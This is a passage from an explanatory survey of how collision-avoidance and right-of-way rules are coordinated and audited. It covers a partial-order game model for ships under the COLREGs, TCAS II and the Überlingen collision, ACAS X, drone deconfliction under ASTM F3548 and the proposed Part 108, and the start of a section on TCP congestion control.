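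Scoring each rule separately can give odd results in these cases. In one simulation by Pedersen and colleagues, a ship had to turn for a vessel ahead and hold its course for another crossing from port. It got the lowest possible score on Rule 17, the rule on holding course, when it just turned to starboard, and the highest when it first sailed in a full circle, although circling is hard to reconcile with holding a course.

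*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the law's own ranking. Under Rule 2, avoiding a collision comes before the duties to give way and stand on. The COLREGs don't rank those two duties against each other, so the paper leaves them unranked. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs have no order.

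A path scores zero on each duty the ship meets and a negative number on each duty it breaches, with lower scores for worse breaches. Path y is at least as good as path x if, for every duty on which y scores lower, y scores higher on some higher-ranked duty. The ship in the middle might have three options: turn and breach its duty to stand on, hold its course and breach its duty to give way, or hold its course until it collides. The third is worse than the first, because avoiding a collision outranks standing on. Neither of the first two is better than the other, so the law permits both.

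An outcome is legal, in this framework, if no ship could have chosen a path that was strictly better under the law, given the paths of the others. Owners may add private aims, such as saving fuel, as long as these rank below the law. They may also rank duties that the law leaves unranked. Lercher and colleagues prove that

NE(true) ⊆ NE(legal)

where NE is the set of Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which no ship can do better by its own standards by changing only its own path. The "true" game includes the private aims, and the "legal" game contains only the law.

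The proof relies on private aims being able to add preferences but never reverse one set by the law. If a ship's path is illegal, another path is strictly better under the law. That path is still strictly better after the owner adds its private aims, so the ship would switch to it, and the original outcome was not an equilibrium. In one three-ship encounter, 102 outcomes were legal. Once the owners also preferred short, fast routes, 17 of these remained equilibria and no new ones appeared. The theorem doesn't cover an owner who ranks saving fuel above obeying the law.

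The researchers tested the method on seven simulated encounters. In each, they chose the equilibrium with the best total legal compliance score across all ships.

| Encounter | Ships | Breaches in the chosen outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | None |
| Crossing, with one ship fishing | 2 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 of standing on |
| Triangle, with one ship fishing | 3 | 1 of standing on |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 of standing on |
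| Encounter with a fishing and a sailing vessel | 4 | 3 of standing on, 2 of giving way |
| "Gauntlet" | 4 | 1 of standing on, 1 of giving way |

No ships collided. To audit each breach, the researchers checked every other path available to the ship while keeping the other ships' paths fixed. They certified a breach as unsatisfiable if none of these paths would have met the duty. They certified it as forced if every path that did better on the duty did worse on another duty that ranked higher or was unranked relative to it. All 13 breaches were forced. In the triangle, for example, each ship could have held its course, but only by doing worse on its duty to give way.

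This result follows from the definitions. If a ship could have reduced a breach by doing worse only on lower-ranked duties, the new path would have been strictly better, and the outcome would not have been an equilibrium. The audits therefore confirm that the software works as intended, and they give outsiders a reason they can check for each breach. But the label "forced" is generous, because it also covers a ship that chose between two unranked duties and could have received the same certificate for the opposite choice. Regulators could narrow the label by ranking the duty to give way above the duty to stand on, which would remove some legal outcomes without adding any.

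The researchers also looked for defectors, ships that ignore the law. In four tests, one ship went straight to its destination at full speed while the others responded legally. An auditor can identify such a ship by checking whether it had a legally better path, without knowing anyone's private aims. The check flagged three of the four. The fourth, Bravo, had to stand on for both of the other ships, so the law required it to go straight ahead. Lercher and colleagues note that a ship in this position can still steer the others toward an outcome it favours without breaking any rule.

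The check relies on public information, including a list of the paths each ship could have taken. In the simulations, this list was short and known to everyone, with 41 paths per ship in the triangle. At sea, an auditor would have to estimate what the ship could do, and its owner would benefit from a short list. The researchers acknowledge that a longer list could change the outcome of an audit. Checking every combination of paths also becomes impractical as ships are added. The largest encounter, with four ships, already had 164,934 combinations.

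The ships also chose their whole paths before the encounter began, whereas real crews adjust as they go. The ships exchanged proposed sets of paths so that they could agree on an outcome without revealing their private aims. In the gauntlet, one method always found the best equilibrium but needed 271 messages, while a quicker one averaged about 17 messages per run but did not always find it. Ships following the COLREGs today usually don't need such messages.

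## How aircraft yield and coordinate avoidance

Pilots have right-of-way rules much like those for ships, and they apply them by watching for other aircraft. Large aircraft also carry a system that exchanges radio messages with an approaching aircraft, so that one climbs and the other descends.

### Right of way

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets the international rules in *Annex 2* (2024). The American equivalent is section 91.113 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Right-of-way rules* (eCFR).

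When two aircraft converge at about the same height, the one that has the other on its right gives way. When they meet head-on, both turn right. Ships follow the same two rules. An overtaking aircraft must keep clear by turning right. Under the international rule, an aircraft is overtaking if it approaches from more than 20 degrees behind the line of the other's wings, slightly less than the angle for ships. Powered aircraft generally give way to gliders, and both give way to balloons.

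ICAO also requires the aircraft with the right of way to hold its heading and speed, as a stand-on vessel must. The American rule, section 91.113, does not, so a pilot with the right of way who turns early may breach only the international rule. Both rules forbid the other pilot to pass over, under or in front of the aircraft with the right of way unless "well clear", but neither specifies a distance.

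Yielding depends on the pilots noticing each other. Section 91.113 requires them, when the weather permits, to stay vigilant "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". An auditor can't check vigilance from a flight path, and at jet speeds it may not be enough. Two jets approaching head-on at 480 knots each close at 960 knots and cover a gap of five nautical miles in under 19 seconds. In that time a pilot has to spot the other aircraft, judge where it is going and change course. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation safety, warns that pilots may see a threat too late or misjudge its motion.

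Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956 because neither crew saw the other, and 128 people died. The accident made work on an automatic collision avoidance system more urgent. The US Congress made airlines install one only after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

### From a radio reply to an advisory

At least 25,000 aircraft carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. It works independently of air traffic controllers, as a last resort when they have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

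Each aircraft has a transponder, a radio that replies when another radio interrogates it. Modern transponders also transmit a 24-bit address, unique to the aircraft, about once a second. TCAS II picks up the address and interrogates that aircraft. It calculates the distance from the time the reply takes to arrive, and the reply contains the altitude.

The system then estimates how long the two aircraft have until they are closest:

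τ = r / c

where r is the distance between them and c is the speed at which it is shrinking. A fixed time gives a pilot the same warning of a fast aircraft as of a slow one, which a fixed distance would not. At high altitude, the threshold for an instruction to manoeuvre is 35 seconds. The two jets above would reach it when they were 9.3 miles apart. Two aircraft closing at only 100 knots would be less than a mile apart, so the system also uses a minimum distance, which is 1.1 miles at high altitude. It runs a similar test on altitude, and both tests must be met.

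The crew usually gets two alerts. The first is a traffic advisory, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft. They must not manoeuvre yet. The second is a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, which gives them a range of vertical speeds. "Climb, climb", for example, means a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute. Pilots must start to respond within 5 seconds. TCAS II never tells them to turn, because it measures direction too inaccurately.

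### Which aircraft climbs

Each system checks for a message from the other aircraft before it chooses a direction. If there is none, it chooses the direction that best suits the two aircraft's positions. If the first system to detect the threat chooses a climb, it transmits a message that restricts the other to downward advisories, and the other must comply. Both aircraft repeat their messages at least once a second until the threat has passed. Neither system can respond by proposing a different direction, and EUROCONTROL notes that "coordination" is a slightly misleading word because each aircraft only announces its intent.

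Occasionally both systems detect the threat at the same moment and both select a climb advisory. The aircraft with the higher 24-bit address then reverses its advisory, which it can do on the next one-second cycle, and the aircraft with the lower address must keep its own.

This tie-break avoids the problem of the two ships that measured an angle differently and both held their course. An address is a fixed number, so both aircraft get the same answer however inaccurate their sensors are. But the tie-break depends on each aircraft having a unique address. EUROCONTROL has reports of aircraft flying with the wrong address, and TCAS II ignores any aircraft whose address matches its own.

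The coordination rule is very easy to audit because the message has a fixed format and meaning, the receiving system has about a second to act on it, and the address identifies each party. Ground stations can receive the messages, so the aircraft's owners do not hold the only record. Manufacturers must also meet a common technical standard before regulators will certify their equipment. Four companies sell different TCAS II products, but all use the same avoidance and coordination algorithms.

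Coordinated avoidance protects an aircraft only from others that take part. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft had the collision avoidance system TCAS II, but the jet's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's system could not detect it.

### The Überlingen collision

TCAS II also depends on pilots to carry out the maneuvers that the two aircraft's systems have coordinated. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany, under the same controller in Zurich. They collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

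The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the events from the flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives times in UTC.

| Time | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller tells the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a descent | TCAS advises a climb as the crew begins to descend |
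| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS advises a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) quotes the controller's first instruction as "descend Flight Level 350, expedite, I have crossing traffic." The article, written while investigators were still analysing the recorders, places this instruction after the advisory to climb. BFU's sequence places it before, so the Tupolev's crew were already obeying the controller when they received the contradictory advisory. One pilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down.

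The two systems had coordinated correctly, assigning one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The controller was not part of that exchange and did not know about either advisory. The Boeing's crew made the first report 23 seconds after their advisory and 13 seconds before the collision.

BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft properly separated, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the advisory. Managers had for years tolerated a practice in which one controller worked at night while the other rested, and this contributed to the first cause. The second arose under rules from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines that BFU called "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". An auditor can establish from the records that the crew flew against the advisory, but it is much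 harder to establish whether they broke a clear rule when the rules conflict.

A near-collision over Yaizu, Japan, in January 2001 had already shown the danger of conflicting instructions from controllers and TCAS. A controller told a Boeing 747 to descend just as TCAS advised it to climb. The crew obeyed the controller, while the crew of a nearby DC-10 followed their own TCAS advisory and also descended. Both crews made violent last-moment manoeuvres that prevented a collision but injured 100 people on the 747.

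### Ranking the controller and the machine

The rules, as EUROCONTROL explains them, now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Even then, they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. A crew that receives a contrary instruction answers "unable, TCAS RA". Once a crew has reported an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating the aircraft from others if it has left its cleared route or height to comply. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS advisories.

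This ranking holds even though TCAS often issues advisories when two aircraft would have passed safely, for example because one is climbing quickly towards a height at which it will level off. Under ICAO's test, an advisory above 10,000 feet is a "nuisance" unless the aircraft would otherwise have come within 2 miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically at the same time. But investigators can apply the test only afterwards, so pilots have to follow the advisory anyway. If each crew decided whether an advisory was necessary, one might ignore it while the other relied on them to comply.

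A pilot who ignores an advisory also weakens the other aircraft's protection, because the other system has restricted itself to one direction based on a message that the pilot is not following. EUROCONTROL warns that this can be more dangerous than if the pilot's aircraft had no TCAS.

Controllers may still give a conflicting instruction before they hear about an advisory. Some countries now send advisories to the controller's screen automatically, though with a delay of up to several seconds. ICAO has not published procedures for using these on-screen advisories.

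### Letting the other aircraft reverse

TCAS II could already reverse an advisory during an encounter if the first one was failing, but the Überlingen collision exposed a gap in this logic. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, did not reverse an advisory when two aircraft were climbing or descending together and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. In the five years after the collision, EUROCONTROL found eight more such cases in European airspace.

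The gap was harder to close because the tie-break normally let only the aircraft with the lower address start a reversal in a coordinated encounter. This keeps the two aircraft from reversing at once, but sometimes the aircraft with the lower address is the one whose pilot is not complying. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) found that the first proposed correction could help in only half of the cases of one type because of this rule. The project developed a second proposal, CP112E, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) and the US Federal Aviation Administration's technical centre then evaluated.

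The resulting version, 7.1, compares the aircraft's actual vertical speed with its advisory. If the pilot is not complying, the system stops assuming that they will, and in a vertical chase it can override the address rule. The aircraft that is following its advisory gets a reversal, and the other gets an advisory that matches what it is already doing. The reversal can come only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory, to give the pilot time to respond, and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest point. At Überlingen these limits would have left about 22 seconds for the system to tell the Boeing to climb.

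Version 7.1 also changed an instruction that pilots misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots climbed or descended faster. One study found 15 such responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. The new wording, "level off, level off", sometimes requires a larger change in vertical speed than necessary but is much harder to misunderstand.

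The correction was slow to reach aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008) lists the failure to reverse as one of two overriding reasons for the new standard. Europe did not require version 7.1 on all large civil aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. The United States still allows older versions.

### How often pilots comply

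EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022) used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The results depend heavily on how one counts compliance. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), reports that pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and flew in the opposite direction to 34%. EUROCONTROL's guide, drawing on the same study, reports that pilots were following 55% correctly after 8 seconds and 54% after 12.

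The study used two methods, which probably explains much of the difference. The guide's figures come from the method that allows for the time an aircraft needs to change direction. Pilots should begin responding within 5 seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. From level flight, an aircraft responding this way reaches a climb of 1,500 feet per minute about 8 seconds after the advisory. If it was descending at 1,500 feet per minute, it needs about 11 seconds. In a check at 8 seconds, the descending aircraft would therefore be short of its target climb rate even though the pilot had done everything correctly.

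By this measure, even the crew that complied at Überlingen was slow. The Boeing took about 14 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, and its vertical acceleration initially changed by about a tenth of g, according to BFU's data.

The guide's method counts only first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and required a change in vertical speed. Most first advisories tell the crew to level off, a fairly ordinary manoeuvre. Pilots did worse when they had to climb or descend. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (slides, 2020) reports that compliance with these advisories never exceeded 30% and up to 22% of responses were in the wrong direction.

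Radar measures pilots' responses imperfectly because advisories can reach the ground up to 3 seconds late, when pilots have only 5 seconds to respond, and because the tracking software's estimates of vertical speed are inexact. The aircraft's own recorder would be more accurate, but the airline holds that data. Still, both methods put correct responses far below what the coordination logic assumes. A pilot may misread the display, follow a controller's instructions instead, or see an aircraft and decide that there is enough room. Relying on sight is risky because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the other crew may be about to respond to their own advisory.

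Airbus has removed the pilot's reaction delay on some aircraft by letting the autopilot follow the collision-avoidance advisory. About a third of its A320-family and A330 aircraft had this function enabled in September 2021.

### ACAS X

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II as fixed rules and thresholds. Since 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration has funded a successor family, ACAS X, in which a computer derives the logic from a model of how aircraft move and a list of penalties for undesirable events.

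A collision has a very high cost, and an unnecessary alert or a reversal has a lower one. The computer then uses dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the possible outcomes to find the best action at each point. In its general form, the calculation is:

V(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here s is a situation, described by quantities such as the heights, vertical speeds and time remaining, and a is an action, which may be to do nothing. C is the immediate cost of the action, P is the probability that the action leads to the next situation s′, and V is the lowest expected cost from that point on. The computer stores the results in a large table before any flight. About once a second during flight, the system estimates the probability of each possible situation and uses the table to pick an action.

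The designers therefore make the important decisions when they set the costs and build the model. An auditor can check that a unit produces the advisory specified in the table, but to find out why that advisory is there, they would have to examine how the designers weighed a slightly higher risk of collision against thousands of unnecessary alerts.

In a European validation study that simulated 12 million flight hours, ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, reduced the number of advisories from 1,624 to 638. TCAS II cut the risk of collision to 4.9% of what it would be without a system, and ACAS Xa cut it to between 3.7% and 4.2%, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. These figures assume that pilots comply. When one pilot did not, ACAS Xa was about 47% safer than TCAS II. It was slightly less effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a system,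 and it caused more large altitude changes.

Simulations can only sample the possible encounters, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to work out when an advisory would be safe, assuming that the pilot responds as expected and the other aircraft keeps the same speed and direction. They compared the results with an early version of the ACAS X table and found advisories that conflicted with their theorem. The proof gave designers a way to find unsafe entries, but it did not show that the finished system is safe or cover a pilot who flies the wrong way.

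ACAS Xa keeps TCAS II's message exchange and priority by address so that the two systems can coordinate. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1 from November 2022, and a European regulation published on EUR-Lex did the same from March 2025. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL reported that some components still needed approval and that it was unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. Two versions for drones, ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu, had published standards but no approval for European airspace.

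## How drone operators' software deconflicts flights before take-off

TCAS coordinates two aircraft in the last half-minute before they might collide. Drone delivery companies try to resolve conflicts much earlier, while both flights are still being planned. Their drones fly low, beyond the pilot's sight, and often without air traffic control. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) web page *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* describes automated systems that coordinate these flights through programming interfaces rather than by radio between pilots and controllers.

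The standards organisation ASTM International set the common rules in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548, 2021), which covers the companies that plan and coordinate flights for drone operators. These providers often compete with each other, and some operators act as their own provider. Developers, regulators and others can use the standard to assess whether a provider conforms.

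### From a plan to a flight

A provider first turns the planned flight into an "operational intent", a series of blocks of airspace. Each block has an outline on the map, a lower and an upper height, and a start and end time. The blocks are larger than the planned path because wind and delays make the drone's exact position uncertain.

The provider then searches a shared index, called the Discovery and Synchronization Service, for other flights nearby. The index lists each flight's provider, times and rough location, but not its exact blocks or its priority. The searching provider must request those directly from the other provider. In Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*, the co-chair of the group behind the standard explains that providers would share plans when their flights are close together, so a company doesn't have to publish all its routes to its competitors.

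Along with these details, the other provider sends a version code, which changes whenever its flight changes. The index rejects a new flight unless the provider entering it submits the current code of every flight listed in the area. The code is therefore evidence that the provider received the other plan. In the hotel booking system, by contrast, an agent that had detected another's claim could leave the same log as one that had not.

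Two flights conflict if any of their blocks overlap in both space and time. A provider must change its plan if the other flight has a higher priority. If the priorities are equal, the flight already in the index keeps its place, unless the regulator allows conflicts between equals. The provider can try another time, height or route, or refuse the flight.

A flight that enters the index is labelled "Accepted". Before take-off, the provider checks for conflicts again and changes the label to "Activated". If the drone later leaves its blocks, the provider marks it "Nonconforming", or "Contingent" if it can't return to the plan. Only providers that offer live monitoring may use the last two labels.

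### A 40-second overlap

Suppose a bakery and a pharmacy deliver by drone in the same suburb through different providers. The bakery's flight will occupy a block above a crossroads from 14:10:00 to 14:12:00. The pharmacy wants the same block from 14:11:20 to 14:13:00. The overlap runs from the later start to the earlier end:

14:12:00 − 14:11:20 = 40 seconds

The drones might cross the block a minute apart, but under the rule, any overlap is a conflict. If the two flights have equal priority and the bakery's flight is already in the index, the pharmacy's flight must change.

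| Time (UTC) | Log entry | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Bakery's flight enters the index and gets version code K7 | Index |
| 14:03:00 | Pharmacy's provider searches the area and finds the bakery's flight | Pharmacy's provider |
| 14:03:01 | Bakery's provider sends the flight's blocks, its priority and K7 | Both providers |
| 14:03:02 | Pharmacy's provider finds the overlap and rejects its own plan | Pharmacy's provider |
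| 14:03:10 | Pharmacy's flight, now 45 seconds later, enters the index with K7 attached | Index |

The first and last entries show which provider filed first and that the pharmacy's provider had the bakery's current plan. If both providers had filed at almost the same moment, the index would have broken the tie by accepting one flight and refusing the other for lacking the accepted flight's code.

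But the index can't show that the plans don't overlap. It holds neither the exact blocks nor the priorities, so it would have accepted the pharmacy's original plan if the provider had attached K7 to it. To prove that breach, an auditor has to compare the two providers' records. Several participants can run synchronised copies of the index, which makes it better evidence than one company's log, but it may not be neutral, because those participants may be the companies under audit.

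Now suppose the pharmacy is delivering emergency medicine and its flight has the higher priority. Its provider can enter the original plan at 14:03:10 despite the overlap, but must send it to the bakery's provider. The bakery's flight has to change, because its provider can't activate it while the conflict remains. The evidence for these steps is the priority in the pharmacy's plan, the notice in both providers' logs, and a new version of the bakery's flight in the index before its activation. If the bakery's drone is already in the air, its provider can warn the operator, but planning can no longer keep the two flights apart.

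Providers must warn by a deadline, but the standard requires them to meet it only 95% of the time. One late warning to the bakery is therefore not a breach, and an auditor would need the records of many warnings to find a breach.

Priority levels have the same weakness as the word "urgent" in the booking rule, since a provider that could choose its own level would have a reason to choose the highest. An auditor would need evidence from outside the flight plan, such as a hospital's order, to check the pharmacy's claim.

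### Fairness when the first to file wins

Giving priority to whichever flight is filed first is easy to audit, because the index records the order and nobody has to judge whose delivery matters more, but it favours companies that know their schedule early. A supermarket that sends a drone to the same depot every hour can file well ahead. A restaurant can't file until someone orders dinner, so its drone has to wait whenever their routes conflict.

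A company could also file flights it may not need, or make its blocks larger than necessary. Large blocks make it easier for a drone to stay inside its plan, but they leave less airspace for other companies.

*FairFly* (2020), a paper on planning routes for drones from several operators, describes two missions that each have ten minutes to finish. A planner could meet both deadlines by giving one drone a one-minute route and the other a nine-minute route, but the paper calls this unfair if a more balanced solution exists. It warns that without a transparent and explicit fairness mechanism, smaller operators may stay out of the market. It defines three notions of fairness, one of which gives priority to privileged operators, so regulators would still have to choose between them.

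The 2021 standard left this problem for later. Glasgow described negotiation between providers as a future feature that would make access fairer, and ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists negotiation, fairness, priority and pre-emption among its topics. Until providers can negotiate, regulators could at least use their logs to measure how many seconds of delay each company accepted for the others. A company that accepted nearly all of the delay would have evidence for a complaint. First-to-file is probably good enough for occasional delays of 45 seconds, but it will be much harder to defend if drones fill the popular routes.

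### Testing competitors' software together

InterUSS, an open-source project hosted by the Linux Foundation, publishes a test suite for these providers. The suite sends requests as a customer would. It might ask one provider's test system to plan a flight, ask a second provider's to plan an overlapping one, and check that the second provider refuses. It can then raise the second flight's priority and check that the provider now accepts it. The suite also inspects what each provider wrote to the index and tries to alter an entry using another participant's credentials.

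The suite reports a result for each requirement. A sample report from InterUSS contains both "Pass" and "Not tested", so a report without failures can still leave some requirements untested. The tests use invented flights and can't show whether a real drone stays inside its blocks, whether an operator acts on a warning, or whether a customer's emergency is genuine. A provider could also pass with one version of its software and run another.

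The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, addressed this last problem by having each participant keep a test system identical to its live one. In March 2022 it ran an automated check of providers for U-space, the European framework for drone traffic services. According to the trade site Unmanned Airspace, checking a new participant took no human coordination, and FOCA received a report with everything it needed to assess whether the participant could join. The check covered only data exchange. European guidance names F3548 as a possible way to comply with the U-space rules.

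In the United States, the FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024) lists the evidence that a provider can submit for approval. Providers that detect conflicts between plans must submit a report from an accepted test system. They should also keep their data for at least 45 days, give it to the FAA within three business days of a request, and record times in UTC. The suggested evidence varies widely from one requirement to another.

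| Requirement | Evidence in the FAA's matrix |
|---|---|
| Handle priorities between flights | Declaration, and a table tracing each requirement |
| Change only its own entries in the index | InterUSS test or equivalent, marked as needing development |
| Warn an operator when a new flight conflicts with an existing one | InterUSS test, marked not applicable because conflicts are not permitted |
| Give lowest priority to planned flights of a provider that is down and unresponsive | InterUSS test, marked not applicable because nobody will mark providers as down |
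| Check over many flights whether an operator's drones stay in their blocks | Service agreement and test data |

The rule on who must change is central to the standard, yet a provider can simply declare that it complies, though the compulsory test report may also cover the rule. The fourth row leaves a practical gap, because if a provider stops responding and nobody can mark it as down, its competitors can't get the version codes for its flights, and those flights may block the area until they expire.

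The last row covers departures from the plan, which the standard limits in aggregate. If drones had to stay inside their blocks 95% of the time, a drone could spend 30 seconds of a ten-minute flight outside them without lowering the operator's average below 95%. When an operator falls short, the provider must notify that operator but does not have to notify the other companies whose flights were at risk. According to the matrix, the American network had no live monitoring role, so providers could not use the "Nonconforming" label to warn each other during a flight.

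### Shared flights around Dallas

Wing, a drone delivery company, says it made the first operational flights in American airspace shared this way in June 2024, with ANRA Technologies and Manna Air Delivery. The FAA later authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver in the same airspace around Dallas. It has since approved other providers, including Airspace Link in September 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace Link receives FAA approval for UTM service provision* quotes Airspace Link as saying that the FAA found the company's service effective at reducing the risk of collisions between drones.

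The largest published figures come from Wing and its competitor Flytrex, which began sharing airspace near Dallas in May 2025. They made about 8,000 deliveries in two towns during January and February 2026 (McNabb, 2026, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*). The companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and in one town Wing's base was only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Flytrex counted no airspace conflicts. The wider FAA evaluation included 17 providers and operators by January 2026.

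This is good evidence that competitors' software can coordinate thousands of real flights without a controller, but weaker evidence of safety. Even if each flight were an independent trial, zero conflicts in 8,000 flights would only show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 in 2,700. The system is also designed to stop conflicting plans before take-off, so a count of zero mainly confirms that it did so. The published figures don't include how often a provider had to change a plan, how long the delays were, which company accepted them, or how often drones left their blocks.

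These approvals are temporary. The FAA has proposed rules, called Part 146, under which it would certify the providers. Lint, who works for the provider SkyGrid, argues that without Part 146 the system used in Dallas has no route to formal certification. SkyGrid would benefit from the rule, but the concern is reasonable, since competitors have little recourse when a provider breaks a voluntary standard.

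### When one of the aircraft has a pilot

The shared index protects drones only from other drones whose providers use it. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a companion set of rules for drones flying beyond their operator's sight, which also covers encounters with crewed aircraft. As the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the proposal, the drone would have the right of way unless the crewed aircraft:

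- is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, a radio system that many aircraft carry, or an approved alternative
- is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled areas around busy airports
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- is over an area in the highest category of population density

The first exception is easier to audit than a pilot's duty to stay vigilant, because anyone with a suitable receiver can record a broadcast. But a hill or building may block the signal. The pilot would then believe that the drone must yield, while the drone's software, without a signal, would operate as if the pilot had to yield. Both might continue, like the two ships that measured an angle differently.

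AOPA (2025), the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, objected that right of way has long depended on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre. Many drones can stop and hover, so they can usually get out of the way more easily. AOPA also questioned whether pilots could perform the new duty. It cited a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study in which the modelled probability of a pilot spotting a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for hobbyist-type drones. Electronics wouldn't necessarily help, because the drones would not transmit ADS-B themselves, according to another pilots' group cited in General Aviation News (2025).

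Crop-dusting, firefighting and medical crews often fly low and away from airports, where the location-based exceptions would rarely protect them. The National Agricultural Aviation Association warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". AOPA wants every drone under Part 108 to be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast their position, and argues that drone companies, as the newcomers, should pay for this.

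Other commenters replied that such equipment would be too expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its safety value. Many favoured wider use of position broadcasts, particularly through cheap portable devices, and some thought the only workable solution was to require broadcasts from all low-flying aircraft. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost to pilots. It also noted that supporters of detect-and-avoid equipment had not answered the practical problems others raised.

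The dispute is partly about who pays, but the pilots have the stronger argument on yielding. They can't give way to a drone they can't see, even if a log would clearly show the breach. Cheap broadcasting devices would help only if pilots carried them and knew when the devices had failed.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. In January 2026, the FAA reopened comments for 14 days with seven questions, mostly about the alternative devices, including whether they can warn a pilot of a malfunction. The FAA then missed its legal deadline of 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there the morning after the deadline.

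## Internet rules for backing off and staying out

Software sending data over the internet should slow down when a network link is full, and automated visitors should stay out of a website when its operator asks them to. Both norms are decades old and depend mainly on people choosing to write software that follows them. Regulators can test whether drone operators meet a standard for sharing airspace before anyone flies, but most internet software faces no such test.

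### Slowing down when packets are lost

Computers send data over the internet in packets. Where a fast link feeds a slower one, a router holds waiting packets in a queue and drops new arrivals when the queue is full. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the internet's traffic, the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, so the sender can infer when one is missing. The sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion.

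In Reno, the classic version of TCP, the sender has a window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. It adds one packet to the window after each round trip without a loss, and halves the window when it detects a loss. If acknowledgements stop altogether, it cuts the window to one packet and waits longer before each new attempt.

Van Jacobson explained the reason for this caution in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, California, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Senders had responded to lost packets by sending more copies, which kept the queues full.

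Reno's rule also predicts how fast a sender will go. Suppose it loses a packet each time its window reaches W. The window falls to W/2 and takes W/2 round trips to recover, with an average size of 3W/4, so the sender transmits about 3W²/8 packets for every one it loses. The loss rate p is then 8/(3W²). Solving for W and dividing the average window by the round-trip time gives

throughput ≈ 1.22 × packet size / (round-trip time × √p)

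where 1.22 is the square root of 3/2. With 1,460-byte packets, a round trip of 100 milliseconds and 1% loss, the result is about 1.4 megabits per second (Mbit/s). If the loss rises to 4%, the rate halves. It also halves for a sender whose round trip takes 200 milliseconds, so even Reno senders don't share a link equally unless they are equally far from their receivers.

### "TCP-friendly" as a norm

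A sender that ignores losses takes the capacity that other senders give up. On a 10 Mbit/s link, a video stream that sends 9 Mbit/s regardless of losses will leave a Reno download with 1 Mbit/s or less. Sally Floyd warned in RFC 2914, *Congestion Control Principles* (2000), that this could lead developers to make their software increasingly aggressive to keep up with one another.

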